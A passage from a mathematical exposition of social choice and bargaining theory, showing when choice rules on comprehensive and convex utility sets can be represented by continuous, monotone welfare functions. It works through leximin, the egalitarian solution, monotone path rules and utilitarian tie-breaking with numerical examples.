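We define R using hulls of two vectors, but F also applies to far more complicated sets. We need to show that F(X) is exactly the set of vectors x in X with x R y for every y in X.

Suppose the rule selects x from X, and let y be any other vector in X. Since X is comprehensive, it contains all of cmp{x, y}. By Arrow's axiom, F(cmp{x, y}) = F(X) ∩ cmp{x, y}, which contains x. So x R y.

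Conversely, suppose x is in X and x R y for every y in X. Let z be any vector that the rule selects from X. By Arrow's axiom again, F(cmp{x, z}) = F(X) ∩ cmp{x, z}. Since x R z, the rule selects x from cmp{x, z}, and therefore from X.

This step does not use continuity. Nakada and Nakamura give a longer argument that approximates X by hulls of finitely many vectors and uses continuity to pass to the limit, because they want the step to cover rules that satisfy only a weaker version of Arrow's axiom. With the full axiom, the limit argument is unnecessary, so efficiency and Arrow's axiom alone give a weakly monotone ordering that fits every choice.

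Efficiency is also slightly stronger than the proof requires. The proof uses its second clause only to guarantee that the rule selects at least one corner of a hull. Nakamura's intermediate Pareto axiom provides this kind of guarantee by requiring the rule to select only weakly Pareto optimal vectors, including at least one at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The proof also works with this axiom in place of efficiency. The resulting ordering satisfies x R y whenever x ≥ y, so the full second clause then follows.

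Arrow's axiom, too, does more than the proof asks. We have applied it only when the smaller set is the hull of two vectors. Xu and Yoshihara (2012), in *Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, build a theorem around this observation. Their domain contains every compact, comprehensive set with at least one strictly positive vector, and their two choice conditions involve only hulls of pairs:

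- if the rule selects x from a set containing y, it selects x from cmp{x, y};
- if the rule selects both x and y from cmp{x, y}, then from any larger set it selects both or neither.

For rules that satisfy strong Pareto optimality and always give everyone more than zero, these two conditions hold if and only if an ordering rationalises the rule. Xu and Yoshihara have to treat vectors with a zero component separately, because a set such as cmp{(3, 0), (5, 0)} is not in their domain. They rank all such vectors equally at the bottom of the ordering, which is harmless because the rule never selects them.

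The theorem doesn't assume continuity or provide a welfare function. A rule that maximises the product and breaks ties in favour of person 1 satisfies all its conditions, but no continuous welfare function W fits that rule.

### A number for each vector

We still have to turn R into a function. When R is a monotone ordering, we can do this by finding, for each vector x, a vector with equal components (t, ..., t) that is exactly as good as x. The number t is then the welfare of x.

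To show that such a t exists, we consider the set of t ≥ 0 for which (t, ..., t) R x and the set for which x R (t, ..., t). Both sets are closed because R is continuous. The first contains the highest coordinate of x and the second contains the lowest, so neither is empty. Every t ≥ 0 belongs to at least one of them because R is complete. Since [0, ∞) can't be divided into two disjoint nonempty closed sets, some t belongs to both. This t is unique, because if t′ > t, everyone is better off in (t′, ..., t′) than in (t, ..., t), so R ranks (t′, ..., t′) strictly higher.

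Define W(x) as this t. In terms of choices, W(x) is the number t for which the rule selects both x and (t, ..., t) from their hull.

If W(x) ≥ W(y), then x is as good as an equal vector that ranks at least as high as the equal vector for y, so x R y. If W(x) < W(y), the same reasoning shows that y ranks strictly above x. W therefore represents R, and it is weakly monotone because R is. The vectors with W(x) ≥ t are those with x R (t, ..., t), and they form a closed set, as do the vectors with W(x) ≤ t. Since this holds for every t, W is also continuous.

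For the three options from the opening example, the construction gives these values.

| Option | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | **5.5** | 3.16 | 1 |
| (6, 3) | 4.5 | **4.24** | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Under the sum, (6, 3) is as good as (4.5, 4.5), since both have a total of 9. Under the product, it is as good as about (4.24, 4.24), since the square root of 18 is about 4.24. Under the minimum, it is as good as (3, 3). The vector (4, 4) gets 4 in every column because it is already equal. All three rules are on a common scale, and the amount by which W(x) falls short of the average is how much average utility could be given up for equality without lowering welfare under each rule.

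A welfare criterion can have this scale even if its definition never mentions equal vectors. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, study criteria inspired by medical triage, which favour the worst-off in normal times and move towards the best average result in a crisis. In one of their illustrations, the welfare v of a vector of survival probabilities is the solution of

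v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum.

The number v appears on both sides because the level of welfare determines the worst-off patient's weight, and this weight affects welfare. If everyone has the same survival probability t, the mean and the minimum are both t, so v = t. Hence v is the equal-vector number. Solving the equation gives v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum).

Suppose two patients have survival probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the only ventilator would multiply either probability by 1.5. Treating the stronger patient gives (0.5, 0.9), with welfare of about 0.583, while treating the weaker one gives (0.75, 0.6), with welfare of about 0.628, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. If all these probabilities are one tenth as large, welfare is about 0.0686 from treating the stronger patient and 0.0670 from treating the weaker one, so the stronger patient gets it. Both decisions maximise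 the same fixed W. The priority can change because the utility vector includes the relevant circumstances.

Some rules of this sort do not define a W. Echenique and colleagues warn against switching abruptly from the mean to the minimum at a threshold. If the mean applies when welfare is below 0.4 and the minimum applies otherwise, then (0.2, 0.9) has no consistent welfare level. Its mean, 0.55, is too high for the mean to apply, and its minimum, 0.2, is too low for the minimum to apply.

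Gérard Debreu's 1954 representation theorem gives another way to obtain W from R. It implies that every continuous, complete and transitive ordering of nonnegative vectors can be represented by a continuous function, whether or not the ordering is monotone. If a continuous ordering ranks x strictly above y, then some vector with rational coordinates ranks strictly between them. There are only countably many such vectors, so we can assign numbers to them one at a time and then extend these numbers to all other vectors, though making the extension continuous takes more work. The lexicographic order lacks this property, because only vectors that give person 1 exactly a rank between (a, 1) and (a, 2), and if a is irrational, none of them has rational coordinates.

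Debreu's theorem is far more general than the equal-vector construction, and we would need it for rules that aren't monotone. For efficient rules, the equal-vector construction is simpler and lets us interpret W in terms of choices.

### The axioms are also necessary

For the converse, suppose W is continuous and weakly monotone, and let F(X) be the set of maximisers of W on X. F(X) is nonempty because X is compact. As we saw earlier, any rule that maximises a fixed ordering satisfies Arrow's axiom. Weak monotonicity gives weak Pareto optimality, the first clause of efficiency.

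The second clause of efficiency follows from weak monotonicity and continuity together. Suppose the rule selects x, and x′ is feasible with x′ ≥ x. Weak monotonicity doesn't apply directly, because some people may be equally well off in both vectors. But if we add ε > 0 to everyone's utility in x′, everyone is better off than in x, so W at the new vector is greater than W(x). As ε shrinks to zero, continuity gives W(x′) ≥ W(x). So x′ is also a maximiser, and the rule selects it.

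This can fail without continuity. Suppose we rank vectors by their minimum and break ties in favour of the smaller total. This ordering ranks x above y if everyone is better off in x, but it generates the egalitarian solution, which violates the second clause. Nakamura avoids the problem by requiring a weakly monotone ordering to satisfy x R y whenever x ≥ y, as well as the condition for strict improvements. The condition for strict improvements is enough for a continuous function, as Nakamura's definitions reflect.

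Finally, suppose the sets Xᵏ converge to X, the rule selects xᵏ from Xᵏ, and the vectors xᵏ converge to x. The limit x is in X because X is closed. Let y be any vector in X. Since the sets converge, there are vectors yᵏ in Xᵏ that converge to y. Because the rule selects xᵏ, W(xᵏ) ≥ W(yᵏ) for every k. It follows that W(x) ≥ W(y) by the continuity of W. Therefore x maximises W on X, which proves closed-graph continuity and completes the proof of the theorem.

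### How many welfare functions fit?

Richter's theorem generally doesn't determine a unique ordering, because the rule may never choose between certain options. Here the ordering is unique because the domain contains cmp{x, y} for every pair of vectors x and y, so the rule compares every pair.

Suppose a function V also fits F exactly. If the rule selects both x and y from cmp{x, y}, both maximise V there, so V(x) = V(y). If it selects x but not y, then x is a maximiser and y isn't, so V(x) > V(y). V must therefore represent R. This argument doesn't assume that V is continuous or monotone.

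The equal-vector function W makes the relation between the two functions explicit. Since x is exactly as good as the equal vector with utility W(x) for everyone, V must assign the same value to both. Writing φ(t) for V(t, ..., t), we get

V(x) = φ(W(x)) for every x,

where φ is strictly increasing. For two people, φ(t) is 2t if V is the sum and t² if V is the product. In the other direction, any strictly increasing φ gives a function that leads to the same choices. W is therefore unique up to an increasing transformation.

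The axioms guarantee that some continuous function fits the choice rule, but other functions that fit need not be continuous. For example, if V equals the total when the total is below 10 and the total plus 1 otherwise, it jumps at 10 but still fits the utilitarian rule. Every function that fits is weakly monotone, because weak monotonicity depends only on the ordering.

### Why the rule must allow ties

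No rule that always selects exactly one point can satisfy the theorem's axioms on this domain, although much of bargaining theory assumes that solutions are single-valued in this way. If a rule selects only x, the second clause of efficiency implies that no other feasible vector is at least as good for everyone, so the rule satisfies strong Pareto optimality. But Ok and Zhou proved that no continuous single-valued rule does so on the class of all compact, comprehensive sets.

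With two people, strong Pareto optimality can force a rule's choice to jump even when the feasible set changes continuously. Suppose the feasible set has one corner fixed at (4, 4) and another that moves along a half-circle around it, from (5, 5) through (5, 3) to (3, 3). At each position, strong Pareto optimality allows the rule to select only one of the two corners. When the moving corner is at (5, 5), the rule must select it because it is better for both people. When the moving corner reaches (3, 3), the rule must select (4, 4) for the same reason. The rule therefore has to switch corners somewhere along the way, and the switch is a jump because the corners are always the same distance apart.

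A rule that allows ties can avoid the jump by selecting both corners at the moment of the switch. The utilitarian rule does this when the moving corner reaches (5, 3), where both totals are 8. Closed-graph continuity permits this because the vectors selected at that moment include the limits of both the earlier and the later choices.

The egalitarian solution is single-valued and continuous on these sets, so weak Pareto optimality alone does not rule out a rule with both properties. But Nishimura and Ok (2014), in *Non-existence of continuous choice functions*, show that if the domain contains all finite sets, no continuous single-valued choice function exists in a compact or path-connected metric space with at least two dimensions, even without a Pareto condition.

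An example in the plane suggests why. Suppose a continuous rule selects only p from {p, q}, and rotate the two points half a turn about their midpoint. The rule must keep selecting the point that started at p, which ends up where q was. But the feasible set is then {p, q} again, so the rule must also select q, a contradiction. Nishimura and Ok conclude that a theory of revealed preference on most infinite spaces must either give up continuity or allow choices of several options. Comprehensive sets evidently allow some continuous, single-valued rules, such as the egalitarian solution, but no efficient ones. On the convex sets of classical bargaining theory, however, Peters and Wakker could work with rules that are Pareto optimal, continuous and single-valued.

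### Ok and Zhou's stronger theorem

Ok and Zhou's main characterisation requires more of the rule and reaches a stronger conclusion. They show that a rule maximises a continuous, strictly increasing (in our terms, strongly monotone) and quasiconcave function if and only if it satisfies strong Pareto optimality, Arrow's choice axiom, upper hemicontinuity and a weak compromise condition.

Arrow's axiom has the same role as before. Upper hemicontinuity requires that, after a small change in the feasible set, everything the rule selects is close to something it selected before. If F(X) is always closed, this is equivalent to closed-graph continuity on this domain, because any sequence of points drawn from sets that converge to a compact set is bounded.

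Replacing efficiency with strong Pareto optimality, which implies it, makes W strongly monotone. Under strong Pareto optimality, no other feasible vector is at least as good for everyone as a selected one, so the second clause of efficiency holds trivially. If x is better than y for somebody and worse for nobody, then cmp{x} contains y, but strong Pareto optimality allows the rule to select only x from this set, so W(x) > W(y).

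However, the theorem no longer covers maximin. It doesn't cover the product either if the domain includes sets such as cmp{(5, 0)}, where person 2 cannot get anything. The product is zero throughout that set, so the rule selects all of it, including (0, 0). Whether this counts against the product or the axiom is debatable, but it's a good reason to have the weaker theorem as well.

The compromise condition concerns the shape of W. A function is quasiconcave if no mixture of two vectors is worse than both of them, or in symbols, if

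W(αx + (1 − α)y) ≥ min{W(x), W(y)} for every α between 0 and 1.

On a graph for two people, the vectors that are at least as good as a given one then form a convex set. The sum, the product and the minimum have this property, but the sum of squares, x₁² + x₂², doesn't. It is 45 at both (6, 3) and (3, 6) and only 40.5 at their midpoint, (4.5, 4.5). The sum of squares is continuous and strongly monotone, so the rule that maximises it satisfies every axiom considered so far. But from the hull of these three vectors, the rule selects (6, 3) and (3, 6) and rejects the compromise between them.

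Nakamura uses an axiom of this kind and notes that Ok and Zhou's has a similar motivation. If the rule selects both x and y from X, and a mixture m of the two is feasible, the rule must also select m or some vector that is at least as good as m for everyone. Nakamura imposes this only when everyone has the same highest attainable utility in X. If we impose it on every set in the domain, a rule that maximises a continuous, weakly monotone W satisfies it exactly when W is quasiconcave.

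If W is quasiconcave, any feasible mixture of two maximisers is also a maximiser, so the rule selects it. The proof of the converse has three cases.

- If one of the two vectors is at least as good for everyone as the other, a mixture of them is at least as good for everyone as the worse one, so W at the mixture is high enough by monotonicity.
- If neither vector is at least as good for everyone as the other and W(x) = W(y), consider cmp{x, y, m}. The only vector in this set that is at least as good for everyone as m is m itself. If W(m) were less than W(x), the rule would select x and y but not m, which violates the axiom.
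- If W(x) > W(y), scale x down towards the origin until its welfare equals W(y). This is possible because W is continuous and lowest at the origin. By the previous two cases, the corresponding mixture of y with the scaled-down vector has welfare of at least W(y), and m is at least as good for everyone as that mixture.

Quasiconcavity is a mild preference for compromise and is compatible with complete indifference to inequality. The utilitarian rule ranks (6, 3), (3, 6) and (4.5, 4.5) equally and selects all three from their hull. Xu and Yoshihara's later survey gives a stricter condition, which they credit to Zambrano. In a symmetric feasible set, a rule must reject x whenever a strict mixture of x with a rearranged copy of x is also feasible. Xu and Yoshihara observe that this requires a degree of both quasiconcavity and inequality aversion. The utilitarian rule satisfies the compromise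 condition but violates this stricter one, because it selects (6, 3) and (3, 6) in the example.

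## What fails when one axiom is dropped?

The three axioms of the central theorem are independent, because for each axiom some rule violates it and satisfies the other two. A small feasible set is enough to tell these rules apart. The set cmp{(1, 2)} is the rectangle of vectors that give person 1 at most 1 and person 2 at most 2.

| Rule | Selects from cmp{(1, 2)} | Violates | What fits its choices exactly |
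|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | every vector from (1, 1) to (1, 2) | nothing | a continuous, weakly monotone function |
| Leximin | (1, 2) | continuity | an ordering, but no function |
| Select everything | the whole set | efficiency, first clause | only constant functions |
| Egalitarian solution | (1, 1) | efficiency, second clause | functions, but none that is weakly monotone |
| All weakly Pareto optimal vectors | every vector with x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 2 | Arrow's axiom | no ordering |

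Without Arrow's axiom, a choice rule may not maximise any ordering. Nakada and Nakamura use the rule that selects all weakly Pareto optimal vectors as an extreme case of leaving outcomes unranked. From the hull of (6, 3) and (4, 4), this rule selects both vectors. If (7, 3.5) becomes feasible, the rule drops (6, 3), because (7, 3.5) is better for both people, but keeps (4, 4). This violates the dual Chernoff axiom, and therefore Arrow's axiom, so no ordering fits the rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which measures each person's utility against the most that person could get, also violates Arrow's axiom.

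For the other rules in the table an ordering does exist. What they lack is a suitable function.

### Leximin

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, compares two vectors by the utility of the worst-off person. If these are equal, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. Maximin accepts (1, 1) from cmp{(1, 2)} even though person 2 could have twice as much without person 1 getting less. Leximin selects only (1, 2). It satisfies strong Pareto optimality, and therefore efficiency, and it satisfies Arrow's axiom because it maximises an ordering.

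Leximin ranks (1 + 1/k, 1 + 1/k) above (1, 2) for every k, since the worst-off person has more than 1 in the equal vector. When k is 100, person 2 gives up 0.99 so that person 1 can gain 0.01. Leximin therefore selects the equal vector from the hull of the two vectors for every k. As k grows, these hulls converge to cmp{(1, 2)} and the selected vectors converge to (1, 1). But leximin ranks (1, 1) below (1, 2) and so does not select it from the limit set, which violates closed-graph continuity.

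No continuous W can fit these choices, because W(1 + 1/k, 1 + 1/k) > W(1, 2) for every k would imply W(1, 1) ≥ W(1, 2). A discontinuous W does no better. For any t, leximin selects (t, t + 1) and rejects (t, t) from cmp{(t, t + 1)}, and for any s > t it selects (s, s) from cmp{(s, s), (t, t + 1)}. Hence

W(t, t) < W(t, t + 1) < W(s, s).

Each value of t would need its own gap on the number line, but t takes uncountably many values and only countably many non-overlapping gaps fit. The same problem arises for the lexicographic order that puts person 1 first. Lexicographic rules are hard to represent because they give one consideration absolute priority over another when both vary continuously. Favouritism isn't the cause, since leximin treats people symmetrically.

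It is possible to approximate leximin. For strictly positive vectors, the function

W(x) = −(1/x₁ᵖ + 1/x₂ᵖ)

is continuous and strongly monotone, and it puts more and more weight on the worst-off person as p increases. When p is 70 or more, it agrees with leximin that (1.01, 1.01) is better than (1, 2). To agree about (1.001, 1.001), p has to be at least 694. Whatever value we fix for p, there is some k for which the function gets the comparison wrong.

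The difficulty also disappears if utilities come in discrete steps. If two people's utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 99, then 100 times the minimum plus the maximum represents leximin. So a formula can rank any finite list of policies by leximin. The theorem rules out a formula that works for all real-valued utilities.

Another possible repair is to keep leximin's choices and add whatever closed-graph continuity requires, which gives maximin. Suppose maximin selects x from X. Raise everyone's utility in x by 1/k, and add the hull of the resulting vector to X. The raised vector has a higher minimum than anything in X, so leximin selects it from the enlarged set. As k grows, the enlarged sets converge to X and the raised vectors converge to x, so a continuous rule must select x from X. No other choices need to be added, because maximin already satisfies the axiom. Anyone who wants continuity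 and agrees with all of leximin's choices must therefore also accept maximin's wasteful choices.

### Efficiency and flat welfare functions

The rule that selects every feasible vector satisfies Arrow's axiom, closed-graph continuity and the second clause of efficiency, under which a rule that selects x must also select any feasible vector at least as good for everyone. It violates only the first clause, because it selects (0, 0) from cmp{(1, 2)}. If W fits this rule, then any two vectors x and y both maximise W on cmp{x, y}, so W(x) = W(y) and W is constant.

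A less extreme rule accepts every feasible vector whose total is at least 5, or, if there are none, those with the largest total. These are exactly the feasible vectors that maximise W(x) = min{x₁ + x₂, 5}. From cmp{(10, 1), (6, 3), (4, 4)} the rule accepts all three corners, but also (3, 2), which is worse for both people than (6, 3), so it isn't weakly Pareto optimal. One might still defend it on the grounds that a total of 5 is enough.

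If we drop only the first clause, a continuous ordering still fits the choices. The proofs that revealed preference is complete, transitive and continuous use only the second clause, Arrow's axiom and closed-graph continuity. By Debreu's theorem, a continuous function W represents this ordering. W never falls when everyone gains, because the rule always selects x from cmp{x}, but it can stay the same, which the first clause would rule out.

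### The egalitarian solution

Dropping the second clause has more serious consequences. The egalitarian solution chooses (1, 1) from cmp{(1, 2)} and rejects (1, 2). It is weakly Pareto optimal, and it satisfies Arrow's axiom because the highest equal vector in a set remains the highest in any subset that contains it. It is also continuous, because the highest equal levels of two sets differ by no more than the Hausdorff distance between them.

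As we saw, a continuous, weakly monotone W never falls when nobody loses, so W(1, 2) ≥ W(1, 1). But the rule's choice from cmp{(1, 2)} requires W(1, 1) > W(1, 2).

We might hope to escape by letting W be discontinuous, especially since the choices themselves are continuous. This fails as well. From cmp{(t, t + 1)} the rule selects (t, t) and rejects (t, t + 1), so W(t, t) > W(t, t + 1). If s > t, then (s, s + 1) is better for both people than (t, t), so weak monotonicity gives W(s, s + 1) > W(t, t). Putting these together,

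W(t, t + 1) < W(t, t) < W(s, s + 1).

The intervals from W(t, t + 1) to W(t, t) are therefore disjoint for different values of t, and again there are uncountably many of them, which is impossible on the real line. So no real-valued, weakly monotone function fits the egalitarian solution exactly.

The argument uses the same pairs of vectors as the leximin argument, with the order within each pair reversed. Both rules choose among the vectors that maximin selects. Leximin chooses those with no waste, and the egalitarian solution chooses the one with no inequality. Either way, the rule needs a strict ranking within each level of the minimum, and there are too many levels for a real-valued function to represent all these rankings.

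With leximin, both inequalities come from choices, so no real-valued function fits, monotone or not. With the egalitarian solution, the second inequality comes from weak monotonicity, because the rule never reveals a preference between (s, s + 1) and (t, t). It selects (s, s) from their hull. A non-monotone function that is −1 at every unequal vector can therefore fit. A weakly monotone ordering also fits, such as the minimum with ties broken in favour of the smaller total. Only functions that are both real-valued and weakly monotone are ruled out.

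Xu and Yoshihara show that, on the domain of compact, comprehensive sets with at least one strictly positive vector, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, Arrow's axiom and a strong symmetry condition. Strong symmetry requires the rule to select only vectors with equal utilities whenever the feasible set is symmetric across individuals.

In their proof for two people, (a, a) is the highest equal vector in X, and m is the highest utility that either person can get in X. No vector in X gives both people more than a, so X lies inside the symmetric set cmp{(m, a), (a, m)}. Strong symmetry and weak Pareto optimality allow the rule to select only (a, a) from that larger set. By Arrow's axiom, the rule also selects only (a, a) from X.

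When X is cmp{(1, 2)}, the larger set is cmp{(2, 1), (1, 2)}. Its highest equal vector is (1, 1), which conflicts with efficiency because it wastes a unit that either person could have had. A weaker form of symmetry avoids this conflict by requiring only that a rule that selects (2, 1) or (1, 2) also select the other. Xu and Yoshihara point out that Nash had no reason to separate the two forms, because they coincide for single-valued rules on convex sets.

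### Why a single choice has to jump

A rule that selects exactly one vector from cmp{(2, 1), (1, 2)} and satisfies strong Pareto optimality must select one of the two corners, so it can't treat them alike. By Ok and Zhou's theorem, no such rule is continuous on all compact, comprehensive sets, and here a very simple change in the feasible set forces the selection to jump.

If the rule selects (2, 1), we gradually reduce person 1's utility at that corner from 2 to 1. By the end the rule must select (1, 2), so at some point it switches corners and person 2's utility jumps by one unit. If the rule selects (1, 2) at the start, we lower person 2's utility at that corner instead.

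The argument does not use Arrow's axiom, so dropping consistency between choices would not help. Adding people would not help either, since we can fix everyone else's utility at 1 at both corners. The egalitarian solution avoids the problem because it always selects (1, 1), which gives the extra unit to no one.

A rule that lists both corners at the switch would hardly satisfy somebody who objected to jumps for practical reasons, such as errors in measuring utility. The group can carry out only one outcome, and picking one from the list brings the jump back. The ties do, however, accurately record that neither corner ranks above the other at the switch.

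### Monotone path rules

If we keep continuity and single-valuedness, we can require only weak Pareto optimality. Mariotti (2000), in *Collective choice functions on non-convex problems*, showed that on comprehensive sets, the rational single-valued rules that are continuous and weakly Pareto optimal are exactly the monotone path rules.

A rule of this kind starts with a fixed curve that begins at the origin, raises everyone's utility as it goes, and eventually leaves every feasible set. The rule selects the last point of the curve that is feasible. The egalitarian solution follows the diagonal, where everyone's utility is equal. Other paths divide gains differently:

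- The path (2t, t) gives person 1 twice as much as person 2. From cmp{(10, 1), (6, 3), (4, 4)} it selects (6, 3).
- The path (t, 2t) gives person 2 twice as much as person 1. From the same set it selects (2, 4), although (4, 4) would give person 1 two more units at no cost to person 2.

Everyone's utility has to rise strictly along the whole curve, or the rule can be discontinuous. Suppose the curve follows the diagonal to (1, 1), runs horizontally to (2, 1) and then rises again. From cmp{(3, 1)} the rule selects (2, 1). If person 2 can get at most 1 − 1/k instead, the curve leaves the set at (1 − 1/k, 1 − 1/k), and as k grows these points converge to (1, 1) rather than (2, 1).

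Every monotone path rule violates the second clause of efficiency, and the interval argument applies to all of them. Let p(t) be a point on the path, and let q(t) be the same vector with one more unit for person 2. From cmp{q(t)} the rule selects p(t), because the path cannot continue without giving person 1 more. So a function W that fits the rule must satisfy W(p(t)) > W(q(t)). If s > t, then q(s) is better for everyone than p(t), and weak monotonicity gives W(q(s)) > W(p(t)). The intervals (W(q(t)), W(p(t))) are therefore disjoint, and there are again uncountably many of them.

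Together with Mariotti's theorem, this implies that no continuous single-valued rule on comprehensive sets exactly maximises a weakly monotone welfare function, even a discontinuous one. This impossibility is stronger than the one for strong Pareto optimality.

On the inclusive reading, where the rule may leave out some maximisers, the path rules do maximise a welfare function. The rule for the path (t, 2t) always selects a maximiser of min{x₁, x₂/2}, which is continuous and weakly monotone. In the example, the maximisers are all the vectors from (2, 4) to (4, 4), and the rule selects (2, 4). If the rule selected every maximiser, it would satisfy every axiom of the central theorem.

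In *Bargaining Under Uncertainty and the Monotone Path Solutions*, Bossert and colleagues (1996) give a reason to take only the first that does not rely on valuing equality for its own sake. They suppose that the bargainers do not know which feasible set they will face, and they require a rule to be efficient when each person judges it by the worst case. The only continuous solutions that meet this requirement are the strictly monotone path solutions.

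A rule that follows a monotone path can give people better worst cases than one that maximises the sum. Suppose the feasible set will be either cmp{(10, 1), (4, 4)} or cmp{(1, 10), (4, 4)}. A rule that maximises the sum selects (10, 1) in one case and (1, 10) in the other, so each person's worst case is 1. The egalitarian solution selects (4, 4) both times and guarantees each person 4. Along a monotone path, no one does better in a case where someone else does worse. This is an advantage when the feasible set is uncertain, but it is a stronger reason for the rule to follow a path than for it to discard a gain to one person that harms no one else once the set is known.

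Mariotti also shows that any discontinuous single-valued rule that is rational and weakly Pareto optimal must be non-anonymous, meaning that it depends on who is who. An anonymous rule that selects only one vector from a symmetric set must select an equal one, because otherwise it would have to select the rearranged copies too. It therefore satisfies strong symmetry, so by Xu and Yoshihara's theorem it is the egalitarian solution, which is continuous. A single-valued rule that avoids waste therefore cannot be anonymous.

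### Breaking utilitarian ties

People often want the utilitarian rule to give a single answer, so they maximise the sum of utilities and pick one of the maximisers. *Non-Rationalizability of Utilitarian Consistent Choice Functions by Continuous Social Welfare Orderings* (Lahiri, 1996) proves that no continuous welfare ordering rationalises such a selection.

On comprehensive sets, no continuous ordering fits the selection. Suppose the selection takes (6, 3) from cmp{(6, 3), (3, 6)}. An ordering that fits must then rank (6, 3) strictly above (3, 6). For every k, (3 + 1/k, 6 + 1/k) has a larger total than (6, 3), so the selection takes it from the hull of the two, and the ordering must rank it above (6, 3). These vectors converge to (3, 6) as k grows, so a continuous ordering would have to rank (3, 6) at least as high as (6, 3), which is a contradiction. If the selection takes (3, 6) instead,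 the same argument applies with the two vectors exchanged.

Lahiri adds that if the selection is also symmetric, no social welfare function rationalises it, continuous or not. On the domain of all compact, comprehensive sets, this conclusion holds even without symmetry. A single-valued selection must choose between any two vectors with the same total, so a function V that rationalises it must give them different values. A vector with a larger total is always chosen over one with a smaller total, so every value of V at the larger total exceeds every value at the smaller one. Each positive total therefore has its own interval between two values of V, and these intervals do not overlap. No such V exists, because there are uncountably many positive totals and the real line can contain only countably many disjoint intervals.

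Lahiri concludes that anyone who wants a rational basis for investment planning should adopt an objective other than the usual utilitarian one. That seems to me to blame the wrong part of the procedure. The utilitarian rule that returns all its ties has a welfare function, the sum. The sum also fits any selection from those ties on the inclusive reading. But no welfare function fits the sum combined with a tie-break that we treat as a strict preference.

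A different objective does not help on comprehensive sets either. For any continuous, strongly monotone W and any t > 0, some other vector is exactly as good as (t, t), since we can give one person slightly more and take the right amount from another. The same argument about gaps then applies. Lahiri's advice works better when feasible sets are convex, because an objective such as the product of positive utilities has a unique maximiser on them.

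Without convexity, several points can maximise the product of utilities, so a single-valued rule needs a tie-break, and the available ones are not very appealing. Xu and Yoshihara report a theorem by Qin, Tan and Wong about single-valued rules for two people. It assumes Nash's IIA, positive utility for both people, equal division when the feasible set is the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and scale invariance, which means that rescaling a person's utility changes the choice in proportion. Only two rules satisfy these conditions. Both maximise the product, but one always breaks ties in favour of person 1 and the other in favour of person 2.

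From cmp{(3, 12), (6, 6), (9, 4)}, where each corner has a product of 36, these rules select (9, 4) and (3, 12) respectively. Neither selects the equal vector, and scale invariance helps to explain why. If we double person 1's utilities and halve person 2's, cmp{(3, 12), (6, 6)} becomes cmp{(6, 6), (12, 3)}. A rule that selects (6, 6) from the first set must therefore select (12, 3) from the second, which is the better corner for person 1, even though the equal vector is available.

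Xu and Yoshihara's refinement, the equitable Nash solution, does select (6, 6) from the three-corner set. Each person's utility is expressed as a fraction of the most that person could get, and the rule selects, among the vectors that maximise the product, those whose smallest fraction is highest. Person 1 could get 9 and person 2 could get 12, so the smallest fraction is 1/2 at (6, 6) and 1/3 at the other two corners. But if (9, 4) is removed, the most person 1 can get falls to 6. The smallest fraction is then 1/2 at both (3, 12) and (6, 6), so the rule selects both, whereas Arrow's axiom would require it to select only (6, 6). The tie-break avoids favouring either person, but it does so by letting the comparison of (3, 12) and (6, 6) depend on whether (9, 4) is available.

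## What changes when feasible sets are convex and one point is chosen?

Lotteries make feasible sets convex if people value them at their expected utility, and on convex sets a rule can select a single vector without jumping as the set changes. In the earlier example with corners (2, 1) and (1, 2), lowering person 1's utility at the first corner forced a strongly Pareto optimal, single-valued rule to switch abruptly. With lotteries, the rule that maximises the product of utilities starts at (1.5, 1.5) and moves gradually as the first corner changes. It selects about (1.25, 1.67) when that corner is (1.75, 1), and (1, 2) when it is (1.5, 1).

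Peters and Wakker study rules of this kind. Their domain consists of all nonempty, compact and convex sets of strictly positive vectors, and the rule selects exactly one vector from each. The sets need not be comprehensive, so the line segment between two vectors is itself a feasible set. This makes little difference to the rules considered here, because a Pareto optimal rule that satisfies IIA selects the same vector from any two sets with the same efficient vectors. (In this section, Pareto optimality always means the strong form.)

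### Comparisons that convexity hides

On comprehensive sets, we compared x with y by looking at what the rule selects from cmp{x, y}. On convex sets, the natural substitute is the segment between x and y, but the rule may select neither endpoint. For example, the Nash rule, which maximises the product, selects (1.5, 1.5) from the segment between (1, 2) and (2, 1). Every convex set that contains both endpoints also contains (1.5, 1.5), whose product is 2.25, while theirs is 2. So on convex sets the rule never selects either endpoint when the other is available, and its choices don't reveal how it ranks the two. From the nonconvex set cmp{(1, 2), (2, 1)}, the product rule selects both, which reveals that it ranks them equally.

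Convexity can also prevent a direct comparison of two points whose products differ. The product is 16 at (4, 4) and 10.5 at (7, 1.5), but the Nash rule selects about (4.4, 3.67) from the segment between them. The rule also selects (4, 4) from the segment between (4, 4) and (5, 3), and (5, 3) from the segment between (5, 3) and (7, 1.5), so (4, 4) is indirectly revealed preferred to (7, 1.5).

Longer chains can link any two vectors with different products. If we raise person 1's utility by 1% and lower person 2's by 1%, the product falls by only 0.01%, and the rule selects the original vector from the segment between it and the new one. Seventy such steps from (1, 2.1) lead to about (2.007, 1.039), which is better for both people than (2, 1). So (1, 2.1) is indirectly revealed preferred to (2, 1), although its product is only 5% larger. A smaller difference between the products requires smaller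 steps, and more of them.

Vectors with equal products remain unranked, because the product falls at every step of a chain. This leaves some freedom in choosing W. On comprehensive sets, every function that fits a rule exactly represents the same ordering. On convex sets, the following function fits the Nash rule as well as the product does:

- W(x) = x₁x₂ if the product is less than 2;
- W(x) = 2 + x₁/(x₁ + x₂) if the product is exactly 2;
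- W(x) = x₁x₂ + 1 if the product is greater than 2.

This function ranks (2, 1) above (1, 2), so it favours person 1 in a way that no choice could reveal. It is also discontinuous, as any function that fits the Nash rule must be if it ranks one of these vectors above the other. If W is continuous and fits the rule, then W(2 + ε, 1 + ε) > W(1, 2) for every ε > 0, so W(2, 1) ≥ W(1, 2). Exchanging the two vectors gives the reverse inequality, so they have equal welfare.

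### What IIA guarantees

A vector x beats a different vector y if the rule selects x from some set that contains y. Peters and Wakker first show that a rule satisfies IIA if and only if it maximises some binary relation, meaning that the selected vector is the only one in the set that stands in the relation to every vector in the set.

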